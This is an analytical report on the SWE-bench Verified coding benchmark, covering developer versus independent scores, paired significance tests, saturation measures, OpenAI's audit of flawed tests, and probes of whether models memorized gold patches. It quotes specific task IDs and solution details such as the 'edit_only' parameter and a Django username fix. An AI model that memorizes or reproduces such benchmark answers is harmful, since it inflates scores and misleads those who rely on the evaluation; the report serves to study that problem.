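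Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, scores on other programming tests rose about as much as on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's score rose from 69.7% to 74.6%, a gain of 0.24 in log-odds, compared with 0.22 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 on SWE-bench Pro. So there is little sign that SWE-bench Verified understated the improvement in coding between these two models. The score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, rose much more, from 17.6% to 52.9%.

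Some of the progress was also in efficiency. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score while writing 76% fewer tokens. Models also improved at work much longer than any of the 500 tasks. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports the company's claim that the model could work on its own for 30 hours, against seven for Opus 4 four months earlier. A test made up mostly of repairs that take under an hour can't measure that kind of improvement.

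### The same models in one scaffold

The developers' scores come from different scaffolds, prompts and effort settings, so they don't show which model was best. Vals AI and the SWE-bench team both ran the leading models in the bare mini-SWE-agent scaffold, and Epoch AI used its own. The table lists their results beside the developers' figures on all 500 tasks. A dash marks a result that is missing or not directly comparable.

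| Model | Developer | Vals AI | SWE-bench team, February 2026 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 69.0% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 69.8% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 76.4% | – | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 75.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | 75.6% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% to 81% | 74.2% | 75.8% | – |
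| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% to 81% | 78.8% | – | – |

In Vals AI's runs, the score rose 0.8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and 6.0 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's runs, the gains were 3.5 and 3.7 points. The total gain over those four months was similar, at 6.8 points for Vals AI and 7.2 for OpenAI, but most of Vals AI's came with GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's was split almost evenly between the two releases.

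The slowdown is milder in the same runs. The best score in mini-SWE-agent rose from 69.0% for GPT-5 to 76.4% in November and 78.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. That is a gain of 9.8 points in a little over six months, compared with 6.4 points in the developers' figures. The best score also kept rising after November, when the developers' record had stalled. The 9.8-point gain may be slightly overstated, because Vals AI has no result for Opus 4.1, which may have been ahead of GPT-5 in August.

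Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and M2.5 all score within about a point of one another in their developers' tests. Vals AI's scores for the same five models span 4.6 points. The developers' scores may therefore cluster just above 80% partly because each company found the setup that suits its own model.

The independent testers also disagree with one another. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, published the percentages from the SWE-bench team's run and welcomed it as a check that the companies had not carried out themselves. In that run, Opus 4.5 came first, Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash tied with M2.5 at 75.8%, and Opus 4.6 came just behind them, but Vals AI put Opus 4.6 four points ahead of M2.5. One possible reason is that Willison's chart labels Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and M2.5 "high reasoning", but not Opus 4.6.

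Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold on 12 February 2026, in the middle of this run of releases, and its default graph now omits all earlier results. With the new scaffold, Epoch AI scores Opus 4.6 two points above Opus 4.5. Vals AI finds the same gap to within a few tenths of a point, but Anthropic's own scores for the two models are level.

A shared scaffold removes one source of unfairness but can still favor one model over another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared leaderboard entries in which two scaffolds had each run the same two models. In two of these comparisons, the scaffold that did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with GPT-4o. No fixed correction could therefore turn one scaffold's scores into a ranking of models that doesn't depend on the scaffold. The data are observational, since the teams chose which models to pair with which scaffolds,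 but the reversals were too large to explain by chance.

### The error bars on 500 tasks

Even a perfectly fair run would leave some uncertainty, because 500 tasks are only a sample of the bugs that a model might have to fix. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the benchmark's builders had drawn 500 other tasks of the same kind. For a score of 80% it is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

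About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the value that an unlimited supply of tasks would give. For GPT-5.2, that range is 76.5% to 83.5%. Averaging ten runs, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, reduces the random variation between attempts but not this error, because every run uses the same tasks.

To compare two models, the simplest method is to combine their errors as if each had faced a separate set of tasks. GPT-5.1's standard error is 1.9 points, so the error of the difference is

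√(1.8² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.6 points.

OpenAI's 3.7-point gain is 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 16% of the time, so by this method the gain could be luck. It would have to exceed 5.1 points to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Opus 4.5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.2 is far too small to pass, and confirming a difference of that size by the same method would take about 30,000 tasks.

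But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 attempted the same 500 tasks, and a test that ignores this is much weaker than it needs to be. A task that both models solve or both fail gives no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, therefore uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. If the models are equally good, those tasks should split about evenly between them.

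The gain of 3.7 points is about 19 tasks. If the two models disagreed on 61 tasks, the median that Liu and colleagues found for neighbouring models near the top of the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 would have solved about 40 of them and GPT-5.1 about 21. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided only about 2% of the time. The gain would be statistically significant if the models disagreed on fewer than about 89 tasks.

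The improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 was probably real, although the ordinary error bars overlap. OpenAI's announcement gives only the totals, so readers can't check the actual split. A significant difference could also come partly from the two setups, which used different levels of reasoning effort.

### What task-by-task results show about the leaders

The SWE-bench team publishes the outcome of every task for the systems on its open leaderboard, so outsiders can run the paired test on those systems. Liu and colleagues used the 134 systems listed for SWE-bench Verified in July 2026, all submitted by the end of 2025. The top two each solved 396 tasks, or 79.2%.

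The researchers compared adjacent systems in the top thirty. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, and the median gap was one task. Comparisons between systems up to five places apart also found no significant differences.

Their method does find differences where they exist. On the original SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks and a wider range of systems, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Within the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified, 194 of the 435 possible pairs differed significantly, or 41 after correcting for the number of tests. The leaderboard could still separate a system that had solved 396 tasks from one that had solved 352, but it couldn't reliably rank the top eight, which had solved between 382 and 396.

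The leaders were hard to separate because they mostly solved the same tasks. All of the top ten solved the same 285 tasks and none solved another 51, so they could differ only on the remaining 164, about a third of the benchmark. In a pair of the strongest systems, the stronger one typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If their successes were unrelated, the figure would be about 77%.

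Dropping the 285 shared successes and the shared failures doesn't help, because the paired test already excluded them. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that still separated the top twenty, the spread in scores more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring pair differed significantly.

Django supplies nearly half the tasks, so another audit, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), tested whether the order would hold if each of the 12 projects counted equally. This reweighting changed scores by up to 12 points across all 134 systems. When the 45 pairs in the top ten were tested together, none showed a reliable difference. The best system on this measure scored 78.0%, with an uncertainty range from 69.4% to 84.6%. The uncertainty was large partly because some projects contribute only one or two tasks.

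Errors in the hidden tests blur the order further. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) used another team's results from running stricter tests on the top thirty systems' patches. For the median system, the stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the patches that had passed the original tests. This share varied by about 2 points from system to system, which could reorder the ranking because neighbours were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

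These audits compare whole systems, and several teams may have built theirs around the same model. A tie between two systems therefore doesn't prove that two different models were equally good, but it does mean that nobody could use the top of the leaderboard to choose between the two systems.

### Plateau and saturation

A plateau is a period in which the best scores rise little. It often accompanies saturation, but each can occur without the other. For example, if every leading model improved by ten points at the same time, the benchmark could stay saturated even though scores were still rising.

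On the leaderboard, saturation seems to have come before the slowdown in scores. Dong and colleagues sorted the top ten systems into tiers, starting a new tier when a system was significantly worse than the leader of the tier above. In September 2024 the top ten were spread over 19.2 points and fell into three tiers. Since March 2025 they have formed only one or two. Scores kept rising quickly for months after that, so the later slowdown can't have caused the loss of separation between systems.

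In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks using a stricter definition, under which a benchmark is saturated only if its top models are statistically alike and close to the highest score it allows. They call it stagnation if the top models are alike but well below that limit, and better models or better testing could end it.

They measure the first condition with an index between 0 and 1. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, call the result R, and compute the index as exp(−R²). A gap that is small compared with its error gives a value near 1. They also replace the number of tasks, n, with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison.

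The five best single-attempt scores that developers had reported by February 2026 ran from 80.9% for Opus 4.5 down to 80.0% for GPT-5.2. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, which gives

standard error = √((0.809 × 0.191 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 22.4) ≈ 0.119

R = 0.009 ÷ 0.119 ≈ 0.076

index = exp(−0.076²) ≈ 0.99.

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" when the index is 0.9 or more. Their formula uses the square root of the number of tasks, which makes the error almost five times larger and raises the index. With all 500 tasks in the formula, the index is 0.88, which is still "high". Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had a high or very high index.

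The index doesn't show whether the models were near the benchmark's limit, because it uses the best score so far in place of that limit. It would be the same whether the remaining 19% of tasks were impossible or merely unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues computed an index of 0.99 for LiveBench too, a general benchmark on which the top models scored about 79%, and interpreted that result as stagnation. For SWE-bench Verified, they cite OpenAI's explanation that flawed tests and exposure to the benchmark during training had distorted the scores.

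The task-by-task results suggest that there was still room to improve. In Liu and colleagues' data, the top ten systems together solved 449 tasks, or 89.8%, while the best single system solved 396. The other leading systems therefore solved at least 53 tasks that the best one failed, though some of those passes may have been lucky. By the stricter definition, this looks more like stagnation than saturation, and scores above 95% later in 2026 support that reading.

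The 51 tasks that none of the ten solved are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues argue that they were mostly difficult rather than broken, because the developers who screened the benchmark in 2024 had estimated they would take longer. The developers expected a third of the 51 to take an engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the whole benchmark. But they expected the other 34 or so to take less than an hour, including about seven that would take under 15 minutes.

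## OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that models failed

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. Better models would raise the score again if the models were at fault, but if the dataset was, the last fifth of the benchmark measured something other than coding skill. OpenAI mostly blamed the dataset. It argued that the leading models had memorized some of the solutions, and it cited an audit in which engineers re-examined tasks that one of its own models kept failing.

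### How OpenAI picked and reviewed the tasks

OpenAI selected the tasks using o3, which was then ten months old. It ran the model 64 times and picked out 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that o3 "did not consistently solve".

OpenAI did not define "consistently", but it probably didn't mean "every time". At launch, o3 failed about 147 of the 477 tasks that OpenAI then used, which is already more than the 138 audited. The number it failed at least once in 64 runs would be higher still. So unless the audit used a stronger setup, it left out some tasks that o3 sometimes failed.

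At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task. If any of them reported a problem, another team checked it. This second check could remove false alarms, but it couldn't catch a flaw that all the original reviewers had missed.

All 138 tasks had passed OpenAI's 2024 screening, in which three developers reviewed each task. In *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview on the Latent Space podcast, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI said that a flaw is much easier to find when reviewers can compare a capable model's best attempt against the tests. She believed that the new reviewers had such attempts. The developers in 2024 had to imagine other correct fixes. Her colleague Mia Glaese, who worked on the original screening, said in the same interview that three reviews per task had perhaps been too few.

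Seeing the failed attempts could also have made the reviewers too ready to blame the tasks rather than the model. They knew that o3 struggled with every task they reviewed, so they may have been more inclined to find flaws. OpenAI could have checked for this bias by mixing in tasks that o3 solved reliably and counting how many of those the reviewers flagged, but it reported no such comparison.

### What the reviewers found

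The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The counts below for the two main types of flaw come from Latent Space, and the rest follow from OpenAI's published percentages.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| All flawed tasks | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |
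| No flaw found | 40.6% | 56 | 11.2% |

A narrow test requires an implementation detail that the task description doesn't mention, so correct fixes can fail. A wide test checks for behaviour that the description doesn't specify.

OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" for even the most capable model or person. Latent Space summarized this as more than 60% of the remaining problems being "unsolvable", which is a stronger claim, because models could still raise their scores by solving tasks that are only extremely difficult.

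The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against extending it to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected those tasks for being hard. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 40.6%, but o3 scored 69.1%. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so flawed tasks make up a growing share of their failures even if the tests don't change.

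*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Outsiders can check only the examples that OpenAI chose to describe.

### A narrow test: pylint-4551

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python lets programmers add type hints to show what kind of value a function expects. In the issue, a user complained that pyreverse ignored these hints. For a function with the input `a: str = None`, where `str` means text, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

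A programmer could fix this by changing the existing functions or by adding a new one under any sensible name. The programmer who wrote the actual pull request added one called `get_annotation`. The new tests load that function by name at the top of the file:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

If the model's patch has no `get_annotation` there, Python raises an import error at this line and never runs the tests below it, so even a patch that draws correct diagrams scores zero.

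The issue gives no hint of the function name. A model might guess it, but then, as Glaese said in the interview, the benchmark measures how well a model guesses function names. The original SWE-bench used a filter meant to remove tasks with this problem, but this task passed both the filter and the review by the three developers.

Some narrow tests are worse because they fail a model for doing what the user asked. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes one from another pylint task, number 4661. The user wanted pylint to follow a common standard and store its data under `~/.local/share/` instead of in its own folder in the home directory. The programmer who fixed the issue chose the system's cache folder, and the hidden test accepts only that folder. None of the top 30 systems on the leaderboard passed.

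### A wide test: sympy-18199

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for a whole number x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. In the issue, a user reported that the function missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, where a and 0ⁿ both leave a remainder of 0. The user's example was `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, whose result should include 0.

Fixing that bug only requires checking whether a is a multiple of p and, if so, including 0 among the answers. But the pull request behind the task closed three issues, and the task description covers only this one. According to the pull request's summary, the function also gained support for non-prime values of p. The usual method for those is to split p into its prime factors, solve the problem for each and combine the answers. For instance, to find an x whose cube leaves the same remainder as 8 when divided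 by 15, one solves the problem for 3 and for 5 separately. This is much more work than fixing the described bug, and nothing in the description suggests that it's needed.

The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI says its models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second name attributes the problem to the task description, which makes sense because the SymPy task would be fair if the model could read all three issues.

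Whether a test is too wide or reasonable depends on how much a good programmer should infer. In their own review of the benchmark, Brand and Denain counted one borderline task as faulty because the user had reported a failure with negative hours, while the tests also covered negative minutes. But a careful programmer fixing the handling of hours might well have checked minutes too.

### The implied ceiling of 83.6%

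If no model could ever pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, 418 would remain, and the highest possible score would be

418 ÷ 500 = 83.6%.

The leading models would then have very little room to improve. Opus 4.5's record of 80.9% would be about 14 tasks short of the maximum, and GPT-5.2's 80.0% would be 18 short.

OpenAI did not publish this figure. When the interviewer asked for a ceiling, Watkins said it was "really hard to say" and thought models might already have reached the highest score possible without contamination. According to Latent Space, the researchers who built the original SWE-bench put the ceiling at 87% to 95%.

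The weakest assumption behind the 83.6% figure is that no model can pass a flawed task. A model can guess a function name, copy a habit from the surrounding code, fix more than the user asked for, or reproduce a memorized answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and later in 2026 several models scored above 95% on the same tests. So 83.6% was never a real limit. At most, it is a rough estimate of what a model could score if it followed each issue literally, never guessed right, and had not memorized any answers.

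The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are correct, but the number of tasks judged flawed depends partly on who reviews them. In its July audit of SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark, OpenAI had engineers and AI agents review the same suspect tasks. The engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken, and the agents judged 27.4% to be. A disagreement of that size on SWE-bench Verified would move the ceiling by several points.

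Some of the 362 tasks outside the audit surely have flawed tests too, which is one reason OpenAI gave a figure for the audited tasks, "at least 59.4%", rather than a total for the benchmark. But o3 solved most of the 362 reliably, and a task that a model keeps passing does not lower the highest score a model can reach, even if its tests are badly written.

### Why Epoch AI had found fewer flaws

Brand and Denain's 2025 estimate for Epoch AI, that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty, comes to 25 to 50 tasks rather than 82. It rests on the 14 faulty tasks, or 35%, among the 40 they read. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks that the top five systems had failed gives

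0.35 × 85 ≈ 30 tasks, or 6% of the benchmark.

They then assumed the same rate for tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved, which raised the estimate to 10%. They thought a looser standard for calling a task invalid would bring the estimate closer to 5%.

OpenAI reviewed more tasks than Brand and Denain did and flagged a larger share of them. At a 35% rate, OpenAI would have flagged about 48 of its 138 tasks, close to the top of Brand and Denain's range. The higher rate accounts for the other 34.

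Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in rates. Brand and Denain's 35% came from only 40 tasks, so it is compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 50%, but OpenAI's 59.4% is outside that range. The difference is more puzzling because Brand and Denain read tasks that all five leading systems had failed, where flaws should be more common, and judged them by strict criteria to get an upper estimate.

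The most likely explanation is the amount of scrutiny, since six or more engineers per task have more chances to notice an unstated requirement than two researchers reading 40 tasks. OpenAI's looser wording may also have contributed, because "extremely difficult" covers tasks that Brand and Denain might have called hard but valid. Epoch AI has since labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, though the page still cites the old estimate.

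Two later groups avoided the problem of a selected sample by examining all 500 tasks. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) compared each pull request with its issue by hand and found 68 mismatches. In 30 of those, the pull request itself was faulty or incomplete, which is a different problem from tests that are too narrow or too wide. They put only one task in their category for tests that require exact wording missing from the issue.

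Aggarwal and Hu used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. Each model read the issue and the tests, but not the project's code or the gold patch. A task counted as flawed only if both models flagged it, and both flagged 117. The standard was broad because one plausible alternative was enough, even if most programmers would have made the choice the test expects.

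| Review | Reviewers | Tasks examined | Flawed tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | Two researchers | 40 | 14 found, 25 to 50 estimated | 5% to 10% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Six or more engineers per task, then a second team | 138 | 82 | 16.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | Three researchers | 500 | 68 | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | Two AI models | 500 | 117 | 23.4% |

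Brand and Denain's estimate now looks too low, at least as a count of tasks whose tests can reject a correct fix. But a task counted in any of these numbers may still be solvable. Wang and colleagues checked the results of 131 leaderboard systems and found that 54 of the 68 mismatched tasks had been solved by at least one of them. Only 34 tasks in the whole benchmark had gone unsolved, and 20 of those showed no mismatch.

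### From flawed tests to the slowdown

OpenAI's reasoning about the tests runs roughly as follows:

1. The best score rose only six points in six months.
2. Most of the tasks that a strong model kept failing have flaws that can reject correct work.
3. So the dataset, rather than the models' ability, explains much of what the leading models still fail.
4. So a higher score no longer shows that a model is better at coding.

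Step 1 is sound, but the inference from step 2 to step 3 is weak, because the audit covered o3's failures and the slowdown happened to later models. GPT-5.2's score of 80.0% means that it failed 100 tasks. Even if it failed all 82 flawed tasks, the other 18 failures need a different explanation. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 almost impossible tasks. If those were among the 82, then only 51 of its failures were on flawed tasks, and the other 49 were on tasks that the auditors had not examined or had found no flaw in. This split is rough, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the 31 came from the 82, or from the same run as the 80.0%, but it suggests that flawed tests accounted for about half of GPT-5.2's failures.

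There is another gap in the argument. A fixed number of impossible tasks lowers every model's score, but it doesn't slow progress until the models start to run out of possible ones. Whether this had happened by late 2025 depends heavily on the ceiling. The log-odds measure of progress can use 83.6% as the maximum instead of 100%. For a score p it becomes ln(p/(0.836−p)):

- August 2024: ln(0.332/0.504) ≈ −0.42
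- August 2025: ln(0.745/0.091) ≈ 2.10
- February 2026: ln(0.809/0.027) ≈ 3.40

With a ceiling of 83.6%, the gain is 2.52 in the first twelve months and 1.30 in the next six, or 0.21 and 0.22 per month. The 2.4-fold slowdown found with a ceiling of 100% therefore disappears. OpenAI did not make this argument, though it is the best one for its view.

This argument is fragile, though. Raising the ceiling to 85%, a difference of seven tasks, brings back a slowdown of about 1.2 times. GPT-5.2 was also already passing tasks that should have been out of reach, so the flawed tasks did not reliably stop models even in December 2025.

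### Hard tasks or bad tests?

The leading models did worse on long repairs than on short ones. In Vals AI's run, GPT-5.2 solved 89% of the tasks that the 2024 developers thought would take under 15 minutes, 72% of those rated 15 minutes to an hour, 38% of those rated one to four hours, and one of the three longest. Flawed tests could fully explain the failures only if they were more common among the longer tasks.

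A model that couldn't do longer work would show a steep fall like this. But harder tasks might also have worse tests, because a bigger change involves more choices and a test can depend on any of them.

Aggarwal and Hu's results let us check this. The next table combines the two longest bands, and its last two columns show averages for the top 30 leaderboard systems.

| Estimated time | GPT-5.2's failures (Vals AI) | Tasks with flawed tests (Aggarwal and Hu) | Solved, flawed tests | Solved, other tasks |
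|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 21 of 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 72 of 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 28 of 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

By this measure, harder tasks have worse tests. The share with flawed tests is more than four times as high in the longest band as in the shortest. But even among tasks where at most one judge had objected to the tests, the systems' success rate fell from 93% to 68% as tasks got longer.

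It is possible to estimate how much each effect contributed. Taking all tasks together, the top 30 systems solved about 86% of the shortest tasks and 38% of the longest, a fall of 48 points. If only 13% of the longest tasks had flawed tests, as in the shortest band, the systems would have solved about

0.13 × 16% + 0.87 × 68% ≈ 61%

of them. So roughly 23 points of the fall go with the flawed tests, and the other 25 with tasks that were harder for other reasons.

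That split depends on the accuracy of the AI judges. On tasks that earlier reviews had established as flawed or sound, the two judges together caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. But those were clear cases, and the judges may be less accurate on borderline tasks. They could also have mistaken difficulty for unfairness, since they can find more to object to in a long task with many requirements.

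Aggarwal and Hu therefore tested the verdicts by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flawed tests by removing only requirements that the issue didn't specify. The loosened tests still had to fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. They then reran 2,186 patches from the top 30 systems. These patches had failed the flawed tests without breaking anything else, and 61% of them passed the loosened tests.

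Some of those patches were incorrect, because a weaker test also lets more bad patches through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers read a sample from each, and in four of them the patches had fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their result as an upper limit on how many correct patches the flawed tests had rejected.

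Even that upper limit leaves many failures unexplained. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks in one leaderboard entry that used the plain mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The loosened tests would add 60, so they account for at most 43% of its 141 failures. They account for at most 39% of failures for the two Opus 4.5 entries tied at the top of the leaderboard. These shares would be higher if the judges missed flaws, and lower if some of the patches that passed were wrong.

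These results fit OpenAI's own numbers, which imply that flawed tests caused roughly half of the failures. For the leading models at the end of 2025, the share was probably about 40% to 50%. That is enough to make a one-point lead meaningless, which supports OpenAI's distrust of small gains. But it doesn't show that the models had run out of fair tasks to improve on, because dozens of the remaining failures were on tasks in which nobody had found a flaw.

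## OpenAI's search for memorized solutions

Besides criticizing flawed tests, which can explain why models fail tasks, OpenAI argued that models had seen some of the answers in training. Models might therefore pass tasks from memory, so a rising score might not reflect better programming.

AI developers train their models on large amounts of public code, usually including a recent copy of each of the benchmark's 12 projects. Most of the fixes are years old, so a recent copy already contains the repaired code, and a model can learn a fix without seeing the issue. The training data may also include the pull request, the release notes that announced the change, or the benchmark's own files, which list each task with its gold patch.

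OpenAI warned in its August 2024 release post that models trained on internet text were "likely to be contaminated on the tasks", and Epoch AI raised the same risk in 2025. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models that runs up to September 2023, contains all of the benchmark's 12 projects and the fixes for 78.9% of its tasks.

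### A parameter from the release notes

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI describes one of them, django-14725, in detail. The issue is a request for a way to stop a set of Django forms from creating new database records. The hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, but the issue doesn't include that name, so the tests are narrow like those in OpenAI's audit. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to implement it. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information about the release notes.

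A programmer who had used Django 4.1 would also know the name, and that knowledge would help in ordinary work. On this task, it provided the one detail that the tests required but the issue omitted. OpenAI also says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, because training gives them such missing details, but it published no figures.

It did not explain how GPT-5.2 solved the other 30 tasks either. Memory is a plausible explanation for some of them, but the model may have guessed the solutions to others, or the reviewers may have been wrong to call them almost impossible.

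### How GPT-5 questioned the other models

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. OpenAI chose these models to avoid reasoning models and acknowledged that the three probably differ in ability. The 80.0% score came from GPT-5.2 Thinking, not GPT-5.2-Chat.

GPT-5 had the task's ID, the description, the gold patch and the hidden tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details of the task, adapting its approach to earlier answers. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the answer contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strong cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

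The post gives one recalled fix per model, and they are not equally convincing.

Gemini's output is the strongest example of memorization. Given only the ID django-11099, the model described a bug that let usernames end with a line break. It then reproduced the gold patch, including the corrected pattern and the line numbers, which it could hardly have worked out from the ID.

GPT-5.2-Chat got a task ID and part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query its database when a username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the fix added, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI says that the model output "the exact gold patch", but it put the condition in a different place. In the gold patch, the check comes after Django has looked for the username in another field, such as an email address. The recalled version checks first, which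 would introduce a new bug by rejecting someone who supplied only an email address and a password.

When asked about a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, Opus 4.5 named the file and function, quoted a comment word for word, and reproduced the code beneath it. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were in the old version of the code, which any model working on the task can read. GPT-5 had also already told Opus 4.5 what the change was meant to stop. The answer is good evidence that Opus 4.5 had memorized part of Astropy's source code, but weaker evidence that it had memorized the solution.

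### What the questioning could not measure

Because GPT-5 had the solutions, it could have steered a model towards an answer without stating it. The second judge reduced this risk, but readers can't tell by how much because OpenAI published only a few exchanges.

Repeating the questioning on tasks too new for any of the models to have seen would have been a useful check, because any "strong" result there would be a false alarm. OpenAI also ran its method on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. This suggests that the method doesn't find strong contamination everywhere, though SWE-bench Pro's fixes are also longer and so harder to reproduce in full.

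The larger gap is that OpenAI gives no rate for any model. It says that every model it tested could reproduce a gold patch or exact details of the description for "certain tasks", which could mean five tasks or 200. (Anthropic later screened its own results for memorized tasks, as *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes.)

Even a full count would not show how many points memory had added to a score. A model that can recite a fix when prompted might also have been able to work it out from the issue and the code. Memory might also help a model recognize the right approach in the code even if it cannot recite the fix. Measuring the effect on scores requires comparing results with and without the help of memory, which several outside groups have tried to do.

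### Finding the right file without seeing the code

One way to test for memorization is to withhold information that a model should need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam asked models to name the file containing a bug from the issue text alone. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the tasks, while accuracy on projects outside the benchmark stayed below 53%.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model which files a fix would change, then did the same with two other sets of issues from popular Python projects. They took 500 issues from BeetleBox and 159 from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark, with 109 from its January 2025 release and 50 from its September release. The table gives the range for the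 two models given only the issue text.

| Source of the issues | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63% to 65% | 71% to 73% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% to 45% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% to 19% | 35% to 39% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 8% to 12% | 30% to 34% |

The middle column probably overstates the difference. On the other benchmarks, models often found one file and missed the rest, which suggests that those fixes touch more files. Naming at least one file is a better basis for comparison, and it reduces the advantage of SWE-bench Verified from between three and eight times to roughly two.

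A twofold gap is still large. Prathifkumar and colleagues infer that the models had seen the tasks themselves, since they did much worse on popular projects in the other sets. But familiarity with Django, which supplies nearly half the benchmark, could explain part of the gap even if the models remembered no particular fix. When also given a list of the project's files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file for 84% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 87% of the January SWE-rebench tasks. Most of the advantage on that measure therefore seems to come from knowing how the projects arrange their files.

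### Identical answers and borrowed lines

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) looked for memorization by comparing a model's solutions to the same task across sessions. The idea is that a memorized answer should come out the same every time, while a model that reasons will write somewhat different code in each session. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine tasks, five times each, including all three of OpenAI's published examples.

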